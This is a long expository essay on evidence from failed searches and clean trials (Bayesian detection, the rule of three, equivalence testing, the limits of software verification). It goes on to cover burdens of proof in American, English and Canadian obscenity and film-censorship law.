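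In Sober's account, an observation favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Let d be the probability that a search would find the thing if it were there. If the thing is present, the probability that the search finds nothing is 1 − d. If it is absent, and the search never raises a false alarm, that probability is 1. Finding nothing therefore favors absence by a ratio of 1/(1 − d). A search with d = 0.8 gives a ratio of 5, and one with d = 0.3 gives only about 1.4. For Russell's teapot, d is zero, so the ratio is 1 and finding nothing is no evidence that the teapot is absent.

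To work out how probable it is that the thing is present after all, we also need its probability before the search, p. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(present after a clean search) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a surveyor inspects 1,000 old houses for termites, and 300 of them are infested. If he detects 80% of infestations, he misses 60 infested houses and passes them along with the 700 sound ones. The probability that a house he has passed is infested is then 60 out of 760, or about 0.08, down from 0.3 before the inspection. If he detects only 30%, he misses 210 infested houses and passes 910 in total, so the probability falls only to about 0.23.

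The probability that a house has termites after a surveyor approves it depends on how common termites are, as well as on how thorough the search was. If 90% of the houses had termites, a house approved by the better surveyor would still have a probability of about 0.64 of having them.

We can use this result in the error-cost rule from the previous section. With a threshold of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.3, we can release the product after a clean search if d is at least about 0.74. If the threshold were one in a million, we could release it only if the search missed no more than about two in every million harmful products.

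The detection rate, d, is often the hardest part to establish. One way to estimate it is to plant known examples. An airport, for instance, can hide knives in a hundred suitcases and count how many its screeners find. This works if the planted knives are as hard to find as the ones real smugglers carry, which the airport may not know. With a new kind of danger, there may be no known examples to plant.

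Repeated searches help only if they fail for different reasons. Five independent inspections with d = 0.3 would all miss an infestation about 17% of the time, and if all five found nothing, the probability of termites would fall from 0.3 to about 0.07. But if the surveyor misses termites because he never looks in the attic, he will miss the same ones five times, and the probability stays at 0.23. Standage's advice to look again for harm "in a different way" is therefore sound, even though he thinks absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

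### Counting trials without a failure

The surveyor wants to know whether termites are present. A drug regulator more often wants to know how many patients a drug will harm. If n independent trials produce no harmful events, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

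If the true rate of harm is r, the probability of getting through n trials without a harmful event is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still reasonably plausible after a clean run. For small r, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is therefore about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, at most about one series of 300 trials in twenty would be clean. This does not mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower.

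A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 harmful events in a million uses. Lowering it to one event in a million uses would take three million trials without a harmful event.

Cummings gives a cholesterol drug as another example of a sound argument from ignorance. A company tests the drug on 10,000 people, independent experts find no evidence of harm, and she thinks they can safely conclude that the drug is harmless. Even if all 10,000 people took the drug, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.03%, or 300 in every million people who take it. The experts could properly say that the drug rarely causes harm that appears during a trial.

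The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a company tests 30 patients ten times each, it has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound may be closer to 10% than 1%. The rule also assumes that the trials match the conditions of real use, so a test on 300 healthy volunteers under 40 provides little evidence about 80-year-old patients.

An adversary deliberately violates this second assumption. Three hundred random guesses at a lock's four-digit code will very probably fail, and we can then correctly conclude from the rule of three that random guesses seldom open the lock. But a thief who has watched the owner enter the code will open it on the first attempt. More random guesses would not help us predict this, because the thief doesn't choose his code at random. The same problem arises in testing whether an AI model will help criminals.

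### No difference found, and no difference

The rule of three works when we can tell that the product caused a harm, but for many harms we can't. Some people with high cholesterol have heart attacks whether or not they take a drug, so researchers have to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. They usually call a difference "significant" if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the drug had no effect. Otherwise, they report no significant difference, which readers easily take to mean that there is no difference.

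The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned in *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence* (1995) against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. They described a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

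According to Altman and Bland, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if there was a difference large enough to matter. A significance test of this kind also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore about equally probable whether or not there was such a difference, so on Sober's measure it was almost no evidence that the difference was absent.

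Such mistakes can lead to deaths. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland thought that the many non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the value of one of these drugs, streptokinase.

Statisticians are taught to say that a study that finds no significant difference "fails to reject the null hypothesis" of no difference. *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) compares this careful phrase to the usual warning against arguments from ignorance.

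Researchers who want to show that two treatments are equivalent need another test. They first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Suppose a side effect occurs in 10% of patients who take a drug and 10% of those who don't, and the margin is two percentage points. With 100 patients in each group, the usual 90% interval runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the study has found no difference but has not shown equivalence. With 5,000 in each group, the interval runs from about −1 to +1, which does show equivalence. If only extra harm matters, researchers need only check that the upper limit is below the margin.

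Choosing between these tests is much like choosing who bears the burden of persuasion. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the drug makes no difference, so a small, poor study helps a company that wants to report no harm. The same study wouldn't support that claim under an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. They also can't derive the margin from the data, because how many extra cases of a side effect we should tolerate depends on how bad the side effect is and how much good the drug does.

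### What testing cannot reach

Some products must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing could show they meet the requirement. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for aircraft systems whose failure would be catastrophic is less than one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 34 years, and they would have to start again whenever a failure made them change the program.

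Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could test less by using models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs. They found that these models still needed far too much testing to support claims about such low failure rates.

Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and run the versions together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program went through a million tests and failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Engineers could measure how often two versions fail together, but showing that this is rare enough would take as long as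 testing a single program to the same standard.

Knowledge of how a product works can cover cases that nobody has tried. An engineer can tell from a moped's engine power and air resistance that it will not reach 200 kilometers an hour on a level road, without testing it on every road. In the formula, design evidence lowers p before the search begins. If p is 0.001 rather than 0.3, a search with d = 0.8 that finds nothing leaves a probability of about one in 5,000. The argument may no longer hold if the design changes, for example if an owner fits a bigger engine.

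For software, the strongest evidence that something is absent is a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof rules out buffer overflows in that code, whatever input an attacker chooses. It assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes.

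Testing can find errors in parts of a program that a proof does not cover. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through eleven C compilers and found errors in all of them. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a formal proof for most of its translation steps. They found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but none in the parts it did after about six years of processor time.

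A proof also requires someone to state exactly what must not happen. Programmers can do this for a buffer overflow, which means reading or writing outside a given block of memory. The film distributor has no such definition of harm, and if he and the censor understand harm differently, even a perfect search would not settle their dispute.

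## Who must prove that a work is obscene or harmful

In an American obscenity trial, the prosecutor must prove that a work is obscene, but not that it has hurt anyone or ever will. The law defines obscenity by what a work shows and what value it has. Between 1957 and 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court changed the part about value twice, first making obscenity much harder to prove and then making it easier again.

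### From Roth to Miller

Samuel Roth sold books and magazines in New York, and a jury convicted him of mailing obscene circulars and an obscene book. He argued that the government could not punish him for arousing sexual thoughts unless it proved that those thoughts were likely to lead to antisocial conduct. Justice Brennan rejected this argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Roth v. United States* (1957). He held that the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, does not cover obscenity, so the government needed no such proof. He reasoned that the law had always treated obscenity as "utterly without redeeming social importance".

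Under *Roth*, jurors had to decide whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to "prurient interest", roughly a tendency to excite lustful thoughts. Brennan left obscenity unprotected because he considered it worthless, but jurors did not have to decide separately whether a work was worthless, and nobody had to prove that Roth's circulars were.

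That changed with *Fanny Hill*, a novel of about 1750 in which a country girl becomes a prostitute in London. The attorney general of Massachusetts sued the book itself, as state law allowed, and its publisher defended it in court. Five university teachers of English testified to its literary merit or historical interest, while a headmaster testified that it had no merit. The state's highest court accepted that the novel might have some minimal literary value but still held it obscene, reasoning that a book need not be completely worthless to be obscene.

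The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). Brennan, now writing for only three justices, said the state had to establish that the book appealed to prurient interest, was patently offensive by community standards and was "utterly without redeeming social value". Judges could not weigh the book's value against its prurient appeal, because any value at all was enough to save it. Justice Douglas, who voted for the publisher on broader grounds, remarked that the state had made almost no effort to prove the novel worthless.

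*Girls Lean Back Everywhere*, a law-journal review of Edward de Grazia's history of obscenity trials, quotes a scholar who compared the effect of this test to glasnost, the loosening of censorship in the Soviet Union. Publishers could now defend even the most salacious book by showing that it had slight value.

Marvin Miller mailed out brochures for illustrated sex books. A restaurant manager in Newport Beach, California, and his mother opened an envelope containing five of the brochures and complained to the police, and a jury convicted Miller. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Burger discarded the *Memoirs* test, largely because of the burden of proof it placed on the prosecution. He wrote that *Roth* had presumed that obscenity was worthless, whereas the *Memoirs* plurality had "produced a drastically altered test that called on the prosecution to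 prove a negative", which he called "a burden virtually impossible to discharge under our criminal standards of proof".

But prosecutors had met that burden in the case he was deciding. The California statute already defined obscene matter as "utterly without redeeming social importance", and the jury convicted Miller under it. Illinois kept the *Memoirs* wording after 1973, as states may, and two juries there convicted bookstore attendants for sales made in 1983. Prosecutors had more trouble keeping their convictions on appeal. From 1967, the Court summarily reversed 31 of them because at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the material was protected.

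The main difficulty for prosecutors was probably the word "utterly" rather than the need to prove a negative. They had to rule out every degree of value, so one credible professor who testified that a work had some value could defeat the prosecution. Burger's replacement test still requires prurient appeal and limits obscenity to patently offensive depictions of sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, but the work as a whole need only lack serious value. Burger noted that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not redeem an otherwise obscene book.

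By then Brennan had concluded that nobody could define obscenity clearly enough to justify banning it for consenting adults. In his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), a companion case at the U.S. Supreme Court, he pointed out that the prosecution still had to "prove a negative" by showing that a work lacks serious value. He said it remained to be seen whether this would be easier than proving that the work had no value at all. But the new burden is lighter, because a witness who finds only a little merit no longer defeats the prosecution's case. For the same reason, Brennan expected the new test to allow the suppression of works that the old one would have protected.

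### How prosecutors show that value is missing

The prosecutor's main evidence is the work itself. In *Paris Adult Theatre I*, officials in Atlanta sued two cinemas to stop them showing *Magic Mirror* and *It All Comes Out in the End*. Their only evidence was the films, which they showed to the judge, and testimony from investigators who had bought tickets and seen nothing outside the cinemas that revealed how explicit the films were. The Supreme Court held that the officials did not need expert testimony that the films were obscene, because the films were the best evidence of what they contained. Burger thought that jurors needed no help with such material and that expert witnesses had often made a mockery of obscenity trials. He left open whether an expert would be needed when material was meant for a sexual minority so unusual that jurors could not judge its appeal.

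A prosecutor can therefore meet her burden of production by screening the film. The exhibitor would then be unwise to offer no evidence if the jurors seem unimpressed by it. In *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day, the Court said that the defence should be free to call its own experts.

Screening the film is good evidence that it lacks value only if the jurors would have recognized any value it had. That is reasonable to assume for a film with hardly any plot, but less so for an unfamiliar art form. In 1990, a federal judge in Florida listened to *As Nasty As They Wanna Be*, an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew, and found it obscene. The county sheriff's only evidence was the recording, while two music critics and a political scientist testified for the group that the album had artistic or political value. In *Luke Records v. Navarro* (1992), a federal appeals court reversed the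 ruling. The sheriff had the burden of proof and had not answered the experts, and the court did not accept that the judge could establish a lack of serious artistic value just by listening. So the state can usually do without an expert, but this is risky if the defence has one.

*Taking Serious Value Seriously*, published shortly before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the point, proposed that courts use expert testimony and literary commentary to judge value by an objective or national standard instead of a local one. The Court accepted part of this proposal in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). The judges in the Illinois bookstore trials had told jurors to consider how ordinary adults in the state would view the magazines. The Court held that jurors may use community standards for prurience and offensiveness, but must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. A work's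 value therefore does not depend on local opinion, and a work may pass this test even if only a minority of the population finds value in it.

The Court said the Illinois appeal court should still uphold the two attendants' convictions if it concluded that no rational juror with the right instructions could have found value in the magazines.

Justice Scalia joined the opinion but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively, since many accomplished people have found art in a copy of a soup can. Justice Stevens proposed asking instead whether a reasonable person *could* find value in a work, but Scalia thought the answer would always be yes. Under Stevens's test, the prosecutor would have to show that no reasonable reader could see value in the work, which is nearly as hard as proving it utterly worthless.

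### The seller's knowledge and the standard of proof

The prosecutor also has to prove that the seller had some knowledge of the work's contents. Eleazer Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, stocked *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel about a ruthless lesbian businesswoman. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*, he had never read it, but a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookstore, whether or not the owner knew what was in it.

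The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction in 1959. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who can go to jail for a book he has not read will tend to sell only books he has inspected (quoted in Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, *Obscenity Case Files*, 2013). Customers would then lose many lawful books along with the obscene ones. This is the chilling effect that Kaplow describes, caused here by removing an element that the prosecution would otherwise have to prove.

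The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide in *Smith* how much a seller has to know. It also left open whether a state could sometimes require him to explain why he had not looked inside the book. Legislators have used this leeway to lighten the prosecutor's burden. Until 1969, California prosecutors had to prove that the seller knew the matter was obscene. After that, they only had to prove that he was aware of its character, so it was no longer a defense that he had expected a jury to find it acceptable. The Court approved a similar rule for federal prosecutions in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). The Massachusetts law in the *Fanny Hill* case went further. Once a court had declared a book obscene, the law presumed that anyone who later sold it knew this, and the seller could not rebut the presumption.

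In a civil suit, the state may not have to prove obscenity beyond a reasonable doubt. The city of Santa Ana, California, asked a court to treat a cinema that showed obscene films as a public nuisance, and a state appeal court held that the city had to meet the criminal standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Cooper v. Mitchell Brothers' Santa Ana Theater* (1981) that the Constitution does not require that standard in such a suit and that each state may choose its own.

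A judge who thinks a film probably lacks serious value, but is not sure, must therefore acquit the exhibitor of a crime. In a state that uses the ordinary civil standard, the same judge could still order him to stop showing it. Burger thought civil suits helped exhibitors, who could learn whether a film was unlawful before they risked prison. In the Atlanta case, the state had also let the films keep showing until its courts ruled, in keeping with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a decision about film licensing. But a civil order can remove a film from every cinema in a city on weaker proof than the state needs to fine one cinema owner.

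### England and Canada

Under England's Obscene Publications Act 1959, a book is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The prosecution must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but need not show that any reader will behave badly. In *DPP v Whyte* (1972), the House of Lords held that an effect on readers' minds is enough.

The jury considers literary merit only afterwards, as a defence. Section 4 of the Act protects a publisher if he proves that publication is for the public good because it serves science, literature, art, learning or other objects of general concern. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Calder & Boyars* (1968), a case about the novel *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, that he must prove this on the balance of probabilities. If jurors think that a book tends to corrupt but cannot decide whether its merit justifies publication, they must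 convict, whereas American jurors who cannot decide whether a work has serious value must acquit.

The most famous use of the defence came in 1960, when prosecutors charged Penguin Books over D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Penguin called 35 witnesses, including critics, teachers and a bishop. The prosecution called no experts in reply, and the jury acquitted. Jurors do not give reasons, so we cannot tell whether they thought the novel was harmless or that its merit outweighed the harm. A well-funded publisher could meet the burden of proof, but a small bookseller who cannot find or pay for such witnesses is in a worse position.

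One could defend the English rule with the test from *Morrison v. California*, which allows the burden to shift to the defendant once the state has proved enough to make it fair to demand an explanation. A book's tendency to corrupt readers seems to call for an explanation, unlike the farming in *Morrison*. The defendant's better access to evidence is a weaker reason to shift the burden here, because both sides can read the book and hire critics.

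The Act also requires a seller who pleads ignorance to prove that he had not examined the book and had no reasonable cause to suspect that selling it would be an offence. Under this rule, Eleazer Smith could probably have proved that he had not read *Sweeter Than Life*, but he would also have had to prove that nothing about it should have made him suspicious.

Canada's Supreme Court has made harm the main test of obscenity. The Criminal Code defined obscenity as the "undue exploitation of sex", and in *R v Butler* (1992) the court said that exploitation is undue if it creates a substantial risk of harm. By harm it meant making people more likely to act antisocially, for instance by mistreating women. Explicit sex combined with violence will almost always count as undue exploitation. Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanizing may count if the risk is substantial, and other explicit sex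 between adults generally will not. The judges acknowledged that social scientists disagreed about the effects of pornography, but thought that Parliament could act on a reasoned apprehension of harm.

The same court required more evidence in *R v Labaye* (2005). Jean-Paul Labaye ran a club in Montreal where members had group sex behind a locked door, and the state charged him with keeping a place for indecent acts. Chief Justice McLachlin held that the Crown (the prosecution) must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the conduct causes harm or a significant risk of it. The harm must threaten a value that the constitution or a similar fundamental law recognizes, and it must be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. She expected the Crown would usually need expert evidence. The Crown had shown no such harm to members or the public, so Labaye was not guilty.

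McLachlin added that the more extreme the harm, the smaller the risk that can justify a conviction, and gave a terrorist attack as an example. This agrees with the error-cost formula, in which the threshold falls as the harm from wrongful release rises. Two judges dissented because they thought a community may also prohibit conduct that offends its standards of tolerance, even if nobody can prove harm.

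Canadian law on artistic merit combines features of the other two systems. John Robin Sharpe faced charges of possessing child pornography, including stories he had written, under a law that then excused works of artistic merit. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the court held that the accused only has to point to facts that could support this defence, which the Crown must then disprove beyond a reasonable doubt. The court also said that any objectively established artistic value, however small, is enough, which gave the Crown much the same task as *Memoirs* had given American prosecutors. In 2005, Parliament replaced the defence with a narrower one, which requires a legitimate purpose related to art or certain other fields and no undue risk of harm to children.

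The table compares who carried the burden on merit in a criminal trial under each rule.

| Rule | What the prosecution must prove first | Who must prove merit or its absence | If merit remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, *Miller* | Prurient appeal and patent offensiveness | The prosecution must prove that serious value is absent | Acquittal |
| England, 1959 Act | A tendency to deprave and corrupt | The defence must prove public good | Conviction |
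| Canada, *Sharpe* | That the material fits the statutory definition | The defence must raise merit, and the Crown must then disprove it | Acquittal |

Canadian customs law once required importers to prove that a book detained at the border was not obscene. A Vancouver bookstore that served gay and lesbian readers challenged this rule after years of seizures, and in *Little Sisters* (2000) the Supreme Court held that the state must prove obscenity at the border too.

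### How much proof of harm a law needs

A seller can also challenge the statute itself by arguing that legislators never had good evidence that such material is harmful. In the United States, how much evidence legislators need depends mainly on whether the First Amendment protects the material.

The Atlanta cinemas argued in *Paris Adult Theatre I* that no scientific data conclusively showed that obscene films harm anyone. In 1970, most members of a federal commission had found no evidence that explicit material plays a significant role in causing crime. Chief Justice Burger cited the report of the commission's dissenting members, who saw at least an arguable link. He accepted that conclusive proof was lacking, but held that Georgia's legislators could reasonably decide that a link "does or might exist". He argued that legislators act on unprovable assumptions all the time. Schools assign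 novels because people believe, without proof, that good books improve character, so in his view a state may also assume that obscene books debase it.

This argument would justify banning almost any book if it applied to all of them. Burger excluded laws that plainly impinge on constitutional rights, but the argument still covers obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. If a work lacks serious value, wrongly banning it does little damage, so under the error-cost formula weak evidence of harm is enough to ban it. Protection for valuable works therefore depends on jurors judging their value correctly.

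In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court demanded much stronger evidence. California had banned the sale of certain violent video games to children. The law borrowed from *Miller* and covered only games that, among other things, lacked serious value for minors. But Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that obscenity covers only sexual material, so violent games are protected speech, even for children. California therefore had to meet strict scrutiny by showing that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

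California relied on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others. Scalia objected that most of them showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were tiny. Some children, for example, made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. Anderson had also testified that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and he had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Scalia wrote that the state needed to show a direct causal link and that, because it bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the same research was strong enough for the legislature to rely on. The two justices disagreed both about the studies and about whether judges or legislators should decide what to do when experts disagree.

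*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law that makes websites check their visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The state can keep such material from children, but much of it is lawful for adults, who now have to prove their age to see it. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, held that adults have no right to avoid this check and that the law burdens their speech only incidentally. Texas therefore had to meet intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court did not require Texas to prove a causal link like the one it had demanded from California.

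Under strict scrutiny, Texas would also have had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work as well. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the federal government failed to show this for an earlier law about online pornography because it could not establish that filtering software would be less effective. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought Texas should have to meet the same test, though she acknowledged that its law might pass.

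The Court had no better evidence that sexual material harms minors than that violent games do. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), when it first allowed states to ban the sale of sexual magazines to minors, it acknowledged that studies had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link to harm. Breyer found it strange that a state could forbid a shop to sell a 13-year-old a picture of a naked woman but not a game in which the player tortures and kills one. Scalia answered that Americans have long kept sexual material from children but have no tradition of keeping violent stories, such as *Grimms' Fairy Tales*, from them. This explains why the burdens of proof differ, but it does not show that sexual pictures harm children more than violent games do.

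## Who must prove the case when content is reviewed before release

An obscenity prosecution usually begins after a book has gone on sale. Other laws require a speaker to satisfy an official before showing a film, staging a play or claiming a public benefit. If the official's decision depends on what the speaker wants to say, American courts generally put the burden of proof on the official. They took their main reason from a dispute about property tax.

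### The veterans' oath

In 1954 California added an oath to the application form for its veterans' property tax exemption. Applicants had to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by unlawful means or supporting a foreign government against the United States in a war. Two veterans of the Second World War crossed out the oath, and their local assessors refused them the exemption. One of the veterans, Lawrence Speiser, was a lawyer and represented himself, according to *Speiser v. Randall (1958)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

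As the majority read California law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), an assessor could still deny the tax exemption to a veteran who signed the oath if the assessor doubted it, and the veteran then had to prove in court that he did not engage in the advocacy it disavowed. California's own supreme court had limited the exclusion to advocacy that the state could lawfully punish as a crime. The justices assumed that the state could deny the exemption to people who engaged in such advocacy, so they only had to decide who had the burden of proof.

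In Speiser v. Randall (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the state must prove that speech is unlawful. Justice Brennan reasoned that any court will sometimes get the facts wrong, and that the burden of proof determines which party bears more of that risk. The risk was high in this case because the law drew a fine line, allowing a speaker to defend revolution as an abstract doctrine but not to incite people to start one. Brennan wrote that a speaker who has to prove his speech lawful "necessarily must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than he would if the state had to prove it unlawful.

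Suppose a veteran plans a talk on whether the American revolutionaries were right to take up arms. He thinks nobody could prove he was inciting his audience, but he doubts he could prove he wasn't. He can give the talk and keep his exemption if the state has the burden of proof. But if he has it, the safe choice is to give a milder talk or stay at home, and the state has prevented a talk it had no power to forbid.

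Brennan cited no evidence that any veteran had become more careful. The two who sued had given up money rather than sign, so they were not easily deterred. But people who quietly drop a talk don't sue, and it seems plausible that some would drop one when the test is vague and they gain little from speaking.

Justice Clark, who dissented, thought that a signed oath would have entitled a veteran to the exemption, and that the state's only remedy for a false oath was to prosecute him. He also said that people who ask the state for a benefit normally have to show that they qualify. Brennan answered that refusing someone an exemption because of his speech deters the speech just as a fine would. He accepted that a state can usually make taxpayers prove facts about their taxes, but the assessor here was deciding whether speech was criminal.

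Justice Douglas, who agreed with the majority, added an objection to such oaths that he took from Alexander Hamilton. In 1784 Hamilton complained that a New York election oath troubled honest people and offered everyone else "a bribe to perjury". Such an oath would presumably not stop a real conspirator, who would be willing to sign it falsely.

### Film censorship in Maryland

A film censor can impose a prior restraint, which is an official bar on expression before anyone publishes it. California, by contrast, let veterans speak and withheld money afterwards. From 1916, nobody could show a film in Maryland until the State Board of Censors had licensed it. The board had to license films that were "moral and proper" and refuse any that were obscene or tended to corrupt morals or incite crime. Newsreels were exempt.

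Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the state censorship board. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted Freedman for not submitting it first.

Freedman had planned a test case with a distributor, the Times Film company, and *Revenge at Daybreak* suited them because it was harmless. In 1961 the company had argued in another case that an exhibitor may show any film at least once, whatever its content. It lost five to four, and the majority expressed concern about "the basest type of pornography". Nobody could raise that concern about *Revenge at Daybreak*, so Freedman could accept that states may review films and challenge only how Maryland did so. The U.S. Supreme Court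 allowed this challenge even though he had never applied for a license.

Maryland's procedure put nearly all the burden on the exhibitor. The board had no deadline for examining a film. If it refused a license, the exhibitor could ask for a second examination. If that failed, he had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was protected expression. He could not show the film during the case, however long it took. In the only reported case that gives the timing, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

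Brennan, again writing for the Court, thought a board was likely to be less sensitive to free expression than a judge, because "the censor's business is to censor". He cited as evidence that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. This evidence is limited, because exhibitors may have appealed only when they were sure to win.

The Court reversed Freedman's conviction unanimously. It held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films only if its procedure includes three safeguards.

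**The censor bears the burden of proof.** If the board objects to a film, it must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The board therefore cannot ban a film merely because the evidence is unclear or because nobody sues. Exhibitors and distributors may have little reason to sue, since one film may earn an exhibitor too little to pay for a lawsuit, and in 1965 a distributor could show the film outside Maryland instead, because only four states and a handful of cities still had active censorship laws.

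**Any restraint before a court rules must be brief.** The law must give the board a short, fixed period in which to issue a license or go to court. Otherwise, the board could ban a film by never making a decision. If the board sues, the state may hold the film back only for the shortest fixed period a court needs to reach a sound decision.

**The court decides promptly.** Winning in court does an exhibitor little good if the public has already lost interest in the film. Brennan pointed to a New York law on obscene books that required the judge to rule within two days of the hearing's end. He also suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough to get a final ruling before they advertised the opening.

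Together these rules reverse the default outcome at nearly every stage.

| Situation | Maryland's old law | After *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|
| The board does nothing | The film stays off the screen | The board must license the film or sue within a short, fixed time |
| The board objects, but nobody sues | The film stays off the screen | The exhibitor may show the film |
| A court is considering the case | The film stays off the screen, however long the case takes | The state may hold the film back briefly |
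| The judge cannot decide whether the Constitution protects the film | The film stays off the screen | The exhibitor may show the film |

Putting the burden of proof on the censor and setting a deadline for the court's ruling would each protect exhibitors much less alone. If the censor had the burden but no deadline, he could lose every case and still keep each film out of theaters for six months. If the exhibitor had the burden, he would lose whenever the judge was in doubt, even if the court ruled quickly.

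Under *Freedman*, a film can still be wrongly held back for a short time, since every exhibitor must submit his film and wait. The ruling also leaves open how convinced the judge must be. Justices Douglas and Black would have abolished film censorship, however fast the procedure.

According to MTSU, the decision led every other state that still censored films to stop within two years, while Maryland rewrote its law and continued censoring films until 1981. Having to prove each case may have made censorship more trouble than it was worth. But censorship was already declining. The American Civil Liberties Union had listed 39 other local censorship laws for the Court, and 28 of them were inactive.

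### Where the safeguards apply

The U.S. Supreme Court later applied these safeguards to customs officers who seized imports and postal officials who stopped mail. In *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), it extended them to a city that ran its own theaters.

In October 1971 a promoter asked to stage the rock musical *Hair* at a Chattanooga theater that the city leased. The musical had run for three years on Broadway and played in more than 140 cities. The directors of the city's auditorium had not seen the show or read the script, but had heard that it involved nudity and obscenity. Although the theater was free on the requested dates, they refused because the show would not be "in the best interest of the community".

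The promoter sued within days. The judge quickly held a hearing but considered only whether waiting would do the promoter irreparable harm. Five months passed before he examined the show itself. He found it obscene, as did an advisory jury, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether *Hair* was obscene. The directors had imposed a prior restraint and left the promoter to go to court. There he had carried the burden of persuasion, at least at first, and he had lost his dates in the meantime.

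Justice White found this result very odd because two courts had already held, after a trial, that the production would break the law. He asked whether the city now had to stage it anyway. He had a point about this production, but a city would have little reason to provide the safeguards if a later trial could make up for their absence.

The case also shows why live theater is harder to judge in advance than film, which a censor can watch in full once it is finished. In *Hair*, no actor had to appear in the nude scene, the number who did varied from night to night, and witnesses said the performance differed substantially from the script. Neither the directors nor the judges could therefore have known exactly what a Chattanooga audience would see.

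The safeguards apply less fully when officials license a business instead of a particular work. In 1986 Dallas began requiring licenses for adult bookstores, cinemas, cabarets and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application, but fire, health and building inspectors also had to approve the premises and had no deadline. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the scheme was invalid for businesses engaged in protected speech, but they split evenly over the burden of proof.

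Justice O'Connor, writing for three justices, required a deadline and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to sue or to prove its case. She reasoned that the city was checking an applicant's general qualifications, not judging the content of any book or film. She also reasoned that an applicant whose whole business depends on a license has a strong incentive to sue for it, unlike a distributor with one film at stake.

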